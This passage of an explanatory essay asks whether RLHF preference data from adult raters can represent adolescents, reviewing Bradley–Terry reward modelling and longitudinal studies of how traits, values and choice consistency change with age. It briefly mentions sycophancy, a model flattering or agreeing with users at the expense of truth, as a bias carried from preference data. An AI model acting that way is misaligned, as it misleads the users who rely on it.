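# Can value elicitation represent people whose preferences are still forming?

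## What value elicitation is, and what makes a preference still forming

Value elicitation is any procedure, such as a survey or public consultation, that asks people what they prefer or value so that their answers can guide a system or policy. AI developers usually show somebody two outputs from a model, ask which is better, and train the model on a large number of these choices. The people who make the choices, whether paid or invited, are called raters, and everyone a developer recruits to do this belongs to its rater pool. Nearly all raters are adults. Minors (people under 18) also use the resulting systems, and adolescents (here, minors aged about 11 to 17) do so while their values are still changing.

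Suppose a 14-year-old has fallen out with her closest friend and asks a chatbot what to do. It drafts two replies. Reply A advises her to wait a day and then talk to the friend in person. Reply B takes her side and gives her a message she could send tonight. She prefers B. An adult rater reads the same exchange and prefers A, and only the adult's choice enters the training data. The adult may have chosen well, but the developer has learned nothing about what the girl wanted. If it had asked her, it would have found it hard to decide how to use her answer, since at 16 she might prefer A.

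### From one comparison to a trained model

The main method for turning such choices into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including outputs no rater has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. One adult's choice about one quarrel can therefore affect what the chatbot tells other adolescents about other quarrels. Some related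 methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the chatbot directly on the same choices, without a separate reward model.

This process loses a good deal of information. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen reply need not be good, only better than the alternative on the screen. If the adult in the example thought both replies were poor, or the girl liked B only slightly more than A, the training data would not show it.

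Developers still collect human comparisons in late 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to workers on data platforms, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning. Models now supply some of the comparisons, but the companies do not publish what share. Human judgment remains part of the process because people write the principles that the judging model applies, and the model's interpretation of words like "harmful" comes from text that people wrote.

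The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, *r*, and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If reply A has a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Training starts from the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected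 one.

All this assumes that each reply to a given prompt has one fixed score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that adults pick A over B 73% of the time and 14-year-olds pick B just as often. If all the comparisons come from adults, A scores 1 higher than B. If 14-year-olds supply one comparison in ten, the gap shrinks to about 0.78. If they supply half, it vanishes, and the reward model gives the same scores as it would for a single group that doesn't care. The same can happen with one person who leans towards B at 14 and A at 17. If her answers from both ages are pooled equally, she looks indifferent, although she had a preference at each age. Scoring age groups separately would avoid the pooling, but the developer would still have to decide which of her two scores to use.

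The assumption of a fixed score comes from reinforcement learning, which developed around problems where a given action in a given situation returns a fixed number. Human preferences, however, drift with experience, as Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that they drift during labelling as well as after it, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and later trains on it repeatedly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines another way the assumption can fail, when raters cannot attend to everything in front of them. If their attention is equally limited throughout, the scores only shrink or stretch, but if it is uneven, there may be no way to reproduce their choices with one score per item. The Bradley–Terry fit can then put two items in the wrong order even when the majority got every pair right.

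### Why the same person may answer differently next year

Say the girl sees the two replies again at 15 and picks A. Her view may not have changed. She may have skimmed reply B the first time or clicked on the wrong one, which would be measurement error. Or a passing state may have shaped her first answer, if she was furious with her friend that evening and had calmed down by the weekend. Or a year of friendships may have changed what she wants from an adviser, which would be real development. A preference is still forming if it is likely to change in this last way, through ordinary growing up.

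A developer can reduce measurement error by asking more often and averaging the answers. It can correct for a passing state by asking again on a calmer day, although it is not obvious that it should, since angry evenings are when she consults the chatbot. Neither remedy accounts for development, because even a hundred careful answers at 14 would accurately measure only what she wants at 14.

Studies of repeated moral choices show how much people's answers vary over periods too short for much development. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons across up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features. On comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, people in the larger of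 the two experiments, which had 82 participants, gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On controversial comparisons, participants across both experiments gave a different answer from their usual one about 10–18% of the time. Accidental selections explain little of this variation, because the larger experiment asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

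In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a bigger version and analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people changed their response to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was small (−0.12). When the researchers trained a neural Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

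If an adolescent changes one hard answer in ten over two weeks, that alone does not show that a preference is still forming, because two weeks is too short for development to explain much of the change. Repeating the questions at different intervals helps to separate the causes. A change within one sitting points to measurement error, a change after some days may also reflect mood, and a change that appears after a year and then persists is more likely to reflect development. Statistical models can also use this timing. Bagaini et al. (2025), who study attitudes to risk, use a model that tracks the correlation between test and retest over time and separates systematic variation from measurement error.

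The sorting will always be imperfect. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) distinguishes changes over the life cycle from temporary effects of stress, emotion or depleted self-control, and from the effects of outside shocks such as an economic crisis. A parent's sudden unemployment could permanently change a 14-year-old's values without being part of ordinary development. Psychologists also often use "stability" to mean that people keep their positions relative to one another (rank-order stability), which can hold even when all the students in a school year change their views together.

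Some apparent changes in preference come from describing the options in too little detail. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of someone who has no general preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" because the choice depends on the time of day, the food and the weather. Likewise, a girl can want blunt advice about homework and gentle advice about friends without changing her mind.

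Choices alone rarely show which explanation is correct. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer and fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues observe that this could be mental fatigue, which a developer should presumably ignore, or a sign that people were working out what they think by making decisions, which the developer should respect. Others kept weighing many features and changing their answers, possibly because their preferences were not yet well formed. For these people, the researchers suggest presenting more cases and aligning the system with the preferences that eventually settle. That might take a few more sessions for adults judging kidney cases, but it might take years for a 14-year-old, who needs the chatbot's answer well before then.

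### Preferences and interests

A person's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she now prefers it. The girl may prefer reply B, but it may still be bad for her if the message ends the friendship. Whether a preference will last is a separate matter. A 14-year-old's passion for a band will probably fade, but her interests don't require a chatbot to discount it in the meantime. A taste for smoking can last fifty years and be bad for her the whole time. So "she will grow out of it" and "it will hurt her" are different reasons for setting a preference aside, and each needs its own evidence.

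Adults' comparisons don't measure their interests directly either, because adults also tend to favor replies that take their side. Lambert lists sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, among the biases that can pass from preference data into a trained model.

The adult rater's choice of A is also hard to interpret. The rater may have thought A was better for the girl, guessed that she would want it, or personally liked calm prose. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choice (what do I want?) and preference (is this better than that?), and Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. The girl might want to send the angry message and also wish she didn't want to, but the training data would record only the letter of the chosen response.

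### What a rater's judgment is for

Only the adult's letter was recorded, and how much that matters depends on why a developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles their judgments can play. The paper does not discuss age, so what follows applies its framework to minors.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. For example, in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne concludes that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced under extension. If so, leaving out minors is not a defect in the pool, and adding them might make it worse at applying the designers' judgment. Any complaint should be directed at the designers,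 who may have given little thought to 14-year-olds when they wrote the instructions.

Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something the designers could not have worked out alone, and whose answers are useful depends on the question. Most adolescents have no expertise to add on whether a medication dose is correct, but they may be the experts on whether a reply will humiliate somebody at school. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and infers that the pool needs a wide range of people. If the designers want to know what the community prefers, the default is a pool that roughly mirrors the community, and a pool without minors gives a biased estimate unless some adults are good judges of what minors think. Even if minors make up a tenth of the pool, their disagreement can disappear completely when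 the developer records only the majority answer to each comparison, whereas recording percentages would preserve some of it.

Under *authority*, raters give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Coyne thinks this requires at least that the raters be a random or representative selection of the general population and that the designers consent to be bound. The absence of minors weakens the claim to authority, because the pool no longer represents everyone the system affects. A defender could reply that real electorates also exclude minors, and few people think their parliaments illegitimate for it. That reply has some force, but it relies on an argument for the voting age, and an argument about fitness to choose a government does not obviously apply to the tone in which a chatbot discusses a friendship.

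Coyne advises using different models for different qualities, so the same omission can be harmless in one case and serious in another. A developer that uses extension to choose its chatbot's house style has no obligation to recruit adolescents. But if a developer says its model reflects what people value, while recruiting only adults and removing those who disagree with its staff, it is claiming an authority that its procedure cannot justify.

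A developer that wants to represent minors has three broad options. It can question young people themselves, which is direct elicitation. It can have a proxy, such as a parent, a teacher or another model, answer on a young person's behalf. Or it can estimate an idealised preference, which is what the young person would want under better conditions, such as having more information or being more mature.

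## How far values and preferences change from childhood to adulthood

All three options depend on how fast young people's preferences change. If a 14-year-old will want much the same things at 18, a developer can ask her once and use the answer for years, but if her values change every few months, even a careful survey soon goes out of date. Psychologists have followed children and adolescents for years, sometimes decades, to measure this change. However, the statistic they report most often describes how people compare with one another, while a choice between two chatbot replies depends on how one person ranks her own options.

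### Three ways to measure change

Mean-level change is a shift in a group's average score. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their relative positions, which researchers measure by correlating their scores at two times. In an example from W. W. Norton's *Personality Development*, three children score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness, then 40, 60 and 80 as young adults. Each gains 20 points, so the average rises by 20, but the correlation is a perfect 1.0 because they keep their order and spacing. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that two people picked at random keep their order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

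Within-person stability is how far one person keeps the same ordering of traits, values or options over time. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), a study of Americans across 50 years, illustrates it with Cyla, an imagined adolescent who is more neurotic than sociable, and the question of how likely she is to show the same pattern 50 years later. Researchers usually measure this stability by correlating all of a person's scores at one age with the same person's scores at another, which gives a separate correlation for each person.

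A paired comparison depends on this ordering within a person. When the girl picks reply B over reply A, how much her classmates like B is irrelevant, so high rank-order stability cannot guarantee that she will choose B again. Imagine three pupils who rate how much they value safety and independence out of ten. At 13, they give safety 6, 7 and 8 and independence 4, 5 and 6. At 16, they give safety 4, 5 and 6 and independence 6, 7 and 8. Rank-order stability is perfect for both values, yet all three pupils now prefer independence to safety. Any comparisons between the two values that a developer collected from them at 13 would no longer match their preferences.

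Within-person correlations can overstate how stable a person's preferences are, because they partly reflect preferences that nearly everyone shares. Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, had 204 adults rate the qualities of an ideal partner twice, 13 years apart. The two profiles correlated at 0.73 overall, but at only 0.53 for what was distinctive about each person. The shared preferences help a reward model predict what people in general will choose, but they don't help a developer judge whether a particular child's disagreement with adults will last.

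### Personality traits

Personality traits have the longest research record. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, compiled 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, before levelling off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. By the bell-curve calculation above, two children keep their order on a trait about 60% of the time over that interval, and two people in their fifties or sixties do so about three-quarters of the time.

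More recent work gives similar figures. In *Becoming a "Hungry Mind"*, Lavrijsen, Aerts and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis of 189 studies that found an average stability of 0.61. Based on this, they would expect about 0.52 for pupils followed from grade 7 to grade 11. In their own study, which began with 3,409 Flemish pupils, need for cognition (a liking for hard thinking) had a stability of 0.50 between those grades after correction for measurement error. The major personality traits were about as stable. Enjoyment of schoolwork for its own sake was less stable, perhaps because it depends more on the teacher and the class.

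*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that narrow facets of personality were less stable than broad traits. A preference between two replies is narrower than any facet, so the trait figures are probably an upper limit on its stability.

In *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016) report all three statistics for the same adolescents, which is unusual. They tested 234 Spanish pupils on five traits at 12 and again at 15. Rank-order correlations ran from 0.42 to 0.50. Average conscientiousness fell by 0.81 standard deviations, a large drop, and agreeableness by 0.21, while the other three averages barely changed. The median within-person correlation was 0.58. About 6% of pupils had a negative one, meaning that the traits they scored relatively high on at 12 tended to be the ones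 they scored relatively low on at 15.

The researchers also tested whether each profile had changed more than measurement error would explain, and concluded that about 90% had not. But they counted a pupil as stable unless the evidence showed otherwise. On each of the test's three indices, roughly 5% of pupils crossed the threshold for change, which is about what error alone should produce. This could mean that the profiles hardly changed or that the questionnaire was too imprecise to detect the change.

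The fall in conscientiousness is probably temporary. Ibáñez and colleagues cite a cross-sectional study of more than a million people in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness declined from late childhood into early adolescence, then rose quickly from late adolescence. Extending the trend in a pupil's scores between 12 and 15 would therefore wrongly predict a further decline by 25.

### Values, interests and economic preferences

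Most research on values uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction (thinking for oneself) and stimulation (seeking novelty), are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. The ten values form four broader groups: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature).

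Children have recognisable values by the age of five. According to the review in Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues (2025), *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom*, the consistency of their choices grows between about 5 and 9 and then levels out. By 10, the importance they give to each value is fairly stable, and it generally becomes more stable with age. Average priorities still change, however. Children starting primary school tend to rank conservation (tradition, conformity and security) above openness to change, and in Western countries the order later reverses. This reversal can flip a paired comparison. For example, a typical 7-year-old might prefer a chatbot that tells her the rule, but at 13 she might prefer one that leaves the decision to her.

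Values can also change direction between adolescence and adulthood. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which adolescents come to care more about success, power and new experiences, and adults later turn back towards other people and security. The paper's own survey of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 replicated some of this pattern, but it compared different people at different ages, so it cannot separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to a different generation.

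Vocational interests, meaning a liking for certain kinds of work, seem to settle later. A meta-analysis covering ages 12 to 40 found that their stability hardly changed through much of adolescence, rose sharply between 18 and 22, and then stayed level for two decades. *Vocational Interest Development in Adolescence* (Gfrörer, 2021) found that some interests began to stabilize earlier. Among 3,876 German pupils followed from about 11 to 14, correlations from one year to the next increased for four of six types of interest. In other samples, Gfrörer found that whole interest profiles were moderately stable from 11 to 14 and highly stable from 17 to 23. Correlations normally fall as the interval grows, so higher stability over six years than over three is good evidence that interests had become more settled. Average levels of interest also change. *Patterns of Mean-Level Changes in Vocational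 Interests* (Low, 2009) found that scientific, artistic, social and business interests all rose between 12 and 24.

*Stability of Vocational Interests Among the Intellectually Gifted From Adolescence to Adulthood* (Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan, 1995) comes closest to a paired comparison. It tested 162 gifted pupils, 114 of them boys, at 13 and again at 28. The median rank-order correlation across six types of interest was 0.46, and the median within-person correlation was 0.57. The strongest interest was the same at both ages for 42% of participants, against 30% expected by chance. A person's overall pattern of interests can therefore stay fairly similar while their strongest interest changes. The strongest interest at 13 still helped predict the one at 28, since only 25% had moved to an unrelated interest, against 41% expected by chance.

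Personality questionnaires give indirect evidence about economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. *Stability of and change in substance use risk personality* retested early adolescents after 18 months and found test-retest correlations averaging about 0.50 for girls and 0.33 for boys. The researchers suggest that this difference may arise because girls mature earlier. Impulsivity and sensation seeking were more stable than anxiety sensitivity and hopelessness. But agreeing that one often acts on impulse is different from choosing ten euros today over fifteen next month, so these results are weak evidence about patience with money and no evidence about generosity.

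Values take a recognisable shape by about age 10, interests become more stable around the end of school, and personality traits continue to stabilise into middle age. This order is only approximate, because the studies used different questionnaires and retested people after different intervals.

### Correcting for error and projecting forward

Measurement error makes people look less stable than they are. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true one:

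$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

In an invented example, the observed correlation over two years is 0.50 and reliability is 0.75 on both occasions. The estimated true stability is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67, so error accounts for a third of the apparent distance from perfect stability.

The correction can also change which preferences look most stable. For the Spanish pupils, it raises the estimated stability of neuroticism from 0.42 to 0.50 and that of openness from 0.49 to 0.68, because the openness scale was the least reliable at age 12. Measurement error affects very short scales most. In the survey by Gvirtz and colleagues, the two questions about security had an estimated reliability of 0.29. If that estimate is right, people whose concern for security never changed would still show a retest correlation of only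 about 0.29. *Becoming as Open‑Minded and Organized as My Classmates?* also partly attributes the lower stability in one of its two groups of pupils to a scale with two questions per trait.

The correction can miss errors that shift all of a person's answers on the same day, because researchers commonly estimate reliability from how well answers to related questions agree that day. A bad mood that pushes all the answers in one direction increases this agreement, so its effect is counted as a real difference between people.

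The simplest way to project further ahead is to assume that stability decays at a constant rate. In the invented example, a true stability of 0.67 over two years implies about 0.82 over one year and about 0.36 over five. Even small yearly declines compound. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) projects an estimated one-year stability of 0.96 to about 0.65 over ten years, but warns that the rate may not be constant.

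The assumption of simple decay is hard to check because of measurement error. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports average correlations of 0.68 between the first and third years, 0.69 between the third and sixth, and 0.56 between the first and sixth. Under simple decay, the correlation between the first and sixth years should equal the product of the other two, which is 0.47. The students therefore seem to have kept their relative positions better than simple decay predicts. However, measurement error could produce the same gap, because it lowers each observed correlation and so affects the product twice. With a reliability of about 0.84, the three correlations would fit simple decay.

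Measurement error cannot explain why partner preferences depart from a constant rate of change. Driebe and colleagues list earlier studies with retest correlations of 0.85 after three weeks, 0.55 after 27 months, and 0.51 or 0.35 after three years. They found a correlation of 0.42 after 13 years. If preferences changed at a constant rate, a correlation of 0.51 after three years would fall to about 0.05 after 13. The studies used different samples and questionnaires, but these differences are hardly large enough to explain the gap, and the three-week result shows that people can answer such questions consistently.

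More plausibly, some differences between people last and others fade. Suppose that in the invented example 40% of the true variation is permanent and the rest decays at a constant rate. The two-year stability is still 0.67, but the five-year stability is 0.48 instead of 0.36. Stability also increases with age during adolescence, so a rate of decline measured from ages 13 to 15 will probably be too fast for ages 15 to 18. Leaving home or changing schools could speed up the decline. A developer that wants to know how long a 14-year-old's answer remains usable therefore needs measurements at several intervals.

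### Incoherent values and later change

Averages don't show which young people will change, but whether a child's values fit together may help predict it. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 longitudinal samples with 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultural groups: Australia, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, and the Jewish majority and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The average age at the start was 6 to 8 in four samples, 8.5 to 11 in six and 13 to 15 in three. Participants reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years.

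In Schwartz's theory, a child with coherent values gives neighbouring values similar weight and opposing values different weight. A child who gives equal weight to obeying every rule and always going her own way is less coherent. To measure this, the researchers placed the ten values on a two-dimensional map and located each child close to the values she rated highly. The worse the map reproduced her ratings, the higher her incoherence score. They used two maps, one based on the answers of the child's own sample and one fixed in advance by the theory.

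They then measured how much each child's values changed. For all 13 samples, they took the difference between the first two occasions, and for the nine samples with at least three occasions, they also fitted a line through the series. Both ways, they recorded the largest shift in any single value and the spread of shifts across all ten. Combining these choices gave 88 correlations between incoherence and change. Eighty were positive and statistically significant, and neither of the two negative ones was significant. The pooled correlations were 0.29 to 0.40 with the samples' own maps and 0.15 to 0.20 with the theoretical map, so incoherence accounted for 2% to 16% of the variation in change.

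Age made almost no difference to the link between incoherent values and value change, as only one of 16 comparisons between age groups was significant. Children and adolescents may still change at different speeds, but in both groups, those with incoherent values are more likely to change than classmates with coherent ones. With only three adolescent samples, the analysis could have missed a modest age difference.

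Careless or mistaken answers could produce all these results even if children's values did not develop. A bored 10-year-old who ticks boxes at random will produce an incoherent profile, and a different one the next year. A child who misreads a single question can give an extreme answer that fits the map badly, and when the child answers normally the next time, the researchers record a large change.

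The results give the sceptic some support. Raw differences contain the error from both occasions, while a line fitted through three or more occasions averages some of it out. If noise contributes to the link between incoherence and change, the link should be weaker for the fitted lines. The pooled correlations fit this prediction, ranging from 0.20 to 0.40 for raw differences and from 0.15 to 0.29 for the lines. The remaining correlation suggests that something besides noise also contributes, but the comparison is imperfect because it involves fewer samples and the fitted lines still include the first occasion, which also supplied the incoherence score. The result holds for both maps, but this does little to rule out noise because random answers would fit either map badly. A stronger test would measure incoherence on the first occasion and change between the second and third, and would also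 retest each child within a week or two to find out who answers carelessly.

Daniel and colleagues favour a developmental explanation, in which conflict between values pushes young people to reorganise them, but their data cannot identify the mechanism. Incoherent answers could also come from carelessness. Either explanation gives a developer reason for caution, but asking again a week later would help only if the respondent had been careless.

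### Whether adolescents differ from adults in kind

Values keep changing in early adulthood, which weakens the case for excluding adolescents. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) examined two long German panels. One followed highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years from an average age of 28, and the other followed people from the general population for 26 years from an average age of 21. All the values they measured changed up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. As people aged, they cared more about others, security and tradition, and less about status and success. A 25-year-old rater's answers are therefore also likely to shift through ordinary development.

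Comparing correlations across the studies makes the line between adolescents and adults look fainter still.

| Study | Age | Interval | Measured | Rank-order | Within-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibáñez and colleagues | 12 to 15 | 3 years | Traits | 0.42–0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lubinski and colleagues | 13 to 28 | 15 years | Vocational interests | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Driebe and colleagues | about 33 to 46 | 13 years | Partner preferences | 0.42 | 0.73 |

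Partner preferences among adults in their thirties were no more stable in rank order than vocational interests among gifted 13-year-olds over a similar period. Because the two kinds of preference differ, this does not prove that the age groups are equally stable. But it shows that the type of preference a developer asks about and how long it waits can matter as much as whom it asks.

Adults' values are also less stable on average than their traits. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested Australian adults with an average age in the fifties in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Scores two years apart correlated at 0.75 for traits and 0.55 for values. But values were much more stable in people who cared more about them. For having money and possessions, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th.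 Most of the 20 values showed this pattern. Kindness, dependability and security were exceptions, possibly because social norms support them whether or not a person cares much about them. Traits were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak.

Lake and colleagues suggest testing whether the same holds for adolescents. If it does, the girl's strongest convictions could be fairly safe to act on even at 14, while her mild preferences would need frequent checking. Training data that record only which reply she chose would not distinguish her strong preferences from her mild ones.

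Adults may not feel that they are still changing. People tend to report that they changed a good deal in the past but expect to change little in the future, which psychologists call the end-of-history illusion. This could happen because people underestimate future change or exaggerate past change, and memory seems unreliable here. When Driebe and colleagues asked participants how their partner preferences had changed over 13 years, the answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the actual changes. So an adult's sense of having settled is poor evidence that she has, and an adolescent's certainty that she will always feel the same way is no better as evidence.

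A better argument that adolescents are different in kind is that some of their changes later reverse. Conscientiousness dips and recovers, and the growing attraction to status and novelty gives way to concern for others and security. A 14-year-old may therefore be moving away from the preferences she will hold as an adult, while the current trend in a 25-year-old's preferences is a reasonable guide to the next decade. But the underlying organisation of preferences is largely in place by adolescence. The Spanish pupils' traits were related to one another in much the same way at 12 and at 15, and Daniel and colleagues found a recognisable circle of values even in their youngest samples. On this evidence, adolescents differ from young adults mainly in how fast they are changing and in which direction.

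Age is also a crude predictor of whose answers will last. Among the gifted pupils, the correlation between the interests a person reported at 13 and at 28 ranged from −0.71 to 0.99. Some had almost the same interests at both ages, while others' interests had largely reversed.

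## How consistently adolescents choose, and under what conditions

A 14-year-old can hold a clear preference even if she drops it by 17. Finding out whether a preference lasts takes years, but a developer can check in an afternoon whether her answers are consistent and whether she understood the questions. She can pass one check and fail the other. If she always picks the longer of two replies, her answers will be consistent even though she hasn't thought about either reply. She may also think hard about both and still choose differently each time because she likes them equally.

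### Testing whether choices fit together

Economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether a person's choices are consistent. Suppose the girl has eight tokens to spend on juice and chips. On the first page of a questionnaire, juice costs two tokens a box and chips cost one token a bag. On the second page, the prices are swapped.

| | Juice | Chips | She picks | Price of her other pick |
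|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 3 juice, 2 chips | 7 tokens |
| Page 2 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 2 juice, 3 chips | 7 tokens |

She bought less juice when juice got cheaper, which is already odd. On page 1 she chose three juices and two bags of chips, though she could have had two juices and three bags for seven tokens and spent the eighth on another bag. If she always likes having more, she must prefer three juices and two bags to two juices and three bags. On page 2 she chose two juices and three bags, though she could have had three juices and two bags plus another juice, so she must also have the opposite preference. No ranking of the bundles could produce both choices. The example adapts a diagram from *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001).

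GARP applies the same reasoning to longer chains of choices. If her choices show, directly or through a series of other choices, that she prefers X to Y, she must never pick Y when she could have X and a little more. Choices obey this rule exactly when a fixed score for each bundle could explain them. A reward model also gives each option a fixed score, so it can at best treat a rater's violations as noise. Economists measure how serious the violations are with Afriat's index, which estimates the share of the budget the person used efficiently, up to a maximum of 1. In the example it is 0.875, because she effectively wasted one token in eight.

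People can pass the test without choosing wisely, or even sincerely. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to set an adult standard with economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory and mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing themselves. Most picked extreme bundles because they knew this would guarantee a pass, and getting the snacks they liked was secondary. The researchers then switched to undergraduates.

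### Consistency by age

The children in the experiment chose one bundle of juice and chips from each of 11 lists. Each list had three to seven bundles, and the children received their choice from one list drawn at random.

| Age | People | Average violations out of 11 | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% |
| About 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% |
| About 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | – | 8.3 | 2% |

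The 11-year-olds did about as well as the economics undergraduates. But the study included nobody between those ages, so it would have missed a dip in consistency during most of adolescence. The test was also fairly easy, and a harder one might separate children from adults more clearly. Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment with more goods and finer choices in which 57% of university students violated GARP.

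Letting participants revise their answers helped only the youngest. On average, 7-year-olds changed 2.0 of their 11 answers, 11-year-olds 1.2 and undergraduates 0.75. Among the 7-year-olds, those who changed more answers ended up with fewer violations. Revision made no clear difference in the older groups, which the researchers take as a sign that people who changed their answers had no strong preference to begin with.

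*Exploring Choice Errors in Children* (Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler task with 676 primary pupils in and around Naples. Each child saw every possible selection from a set of four pencils and picked a favourite from each, then did the same with four pens. The share of children whose choices fitted a single ranking rose from 14% in first grade to 47% in fifth grade, at about age 10. This was a strict test, because a single slip was enough to fail.

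Caliari and colleagues explain the slips by supposing that children overlook some of the options and pick the best of those they notice. If a child notices each option with probability γ and has to choose one of two, she picks the one she likes less with probability

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

In the school with the poorest pupils, the estimate of γ for pencils rose from 0.67 in first grade to 0.92 in fifth. The chance of picking the less-liked pencil of two therefore fell from about 25% to about 7%. In the most privileged school, it fell from about 15% to 5%. On this account, a young child's preferences may be stable even when her answers are inconsistent, and the remedy is to make sure she has looked at both options. If the options are two long chatbot replies, that could mean reading them aloud or shortening them.

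Consistency also depends on what the choice is about. In one experiment that Harbaugh and colleagues describe, only 9% of college students violated GARP when deciding how much money to share with someone else, but children violated it considerably more often on the same task. *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2019) compared choices about toys, sharing and lotteries among children aged 5 to 11. Neither better transitive reasoning nor better control of attention fully explained how consistency developed across the three.

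The best evidence on how consistently adolescents choose concerns risk. In *Children's rationality, risk attitudes and field behavior*, Castillo, Jordan and Petrie (2018) tested 1,275 eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

The pupils' choices did not fit any of the economic theories the researchers considered, but they were not random. Once the researchers corrected for error, the pupils' attitudes to risk predicted how they later behaved outside the experiment. Inconsistent answers can therefore still reflect a real preference.

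How to correct for error is a hard problem in itself. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, studied Chinese fifth-graders with a model that separates what a child prefers from two kinds of mistake. A child may weigh the options imprecisely, or may not weigh them at all and guess. The probability of choosing B is

$$P(B) = (1-g)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{U_B-U_A}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{g}{2}$$

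where *U* is how much the child values each option, *σ* is the imprecision, *g* is the chance of guessing, and Φ converts the gap between the options into a probability. Take two children who prefer B equally strongly, with a gap of one *σ* (the numbers are invented). A child who never guesses picks B 84% of the time. A child who guesses on four questions in ten picks it 70% of the time, and so appears to care less.

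Intelligence and personality had little direct effect on the fifth-graders' preferences, but they strongly affected how precisely the students chose and how often they guessed. Much of the imprecision persisted from one question to the next, so asking more questions would not average it away. In a standard model, girls appeared more averse to risk than boys, but in a more flexible model that allowed for persistent errors, boys appeared 29% more averse. A developer comparing adolescents with adults could likewise mistake a difference in how carefully the two groups answered for a difference in their values.

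### Calm reasoning and self-control

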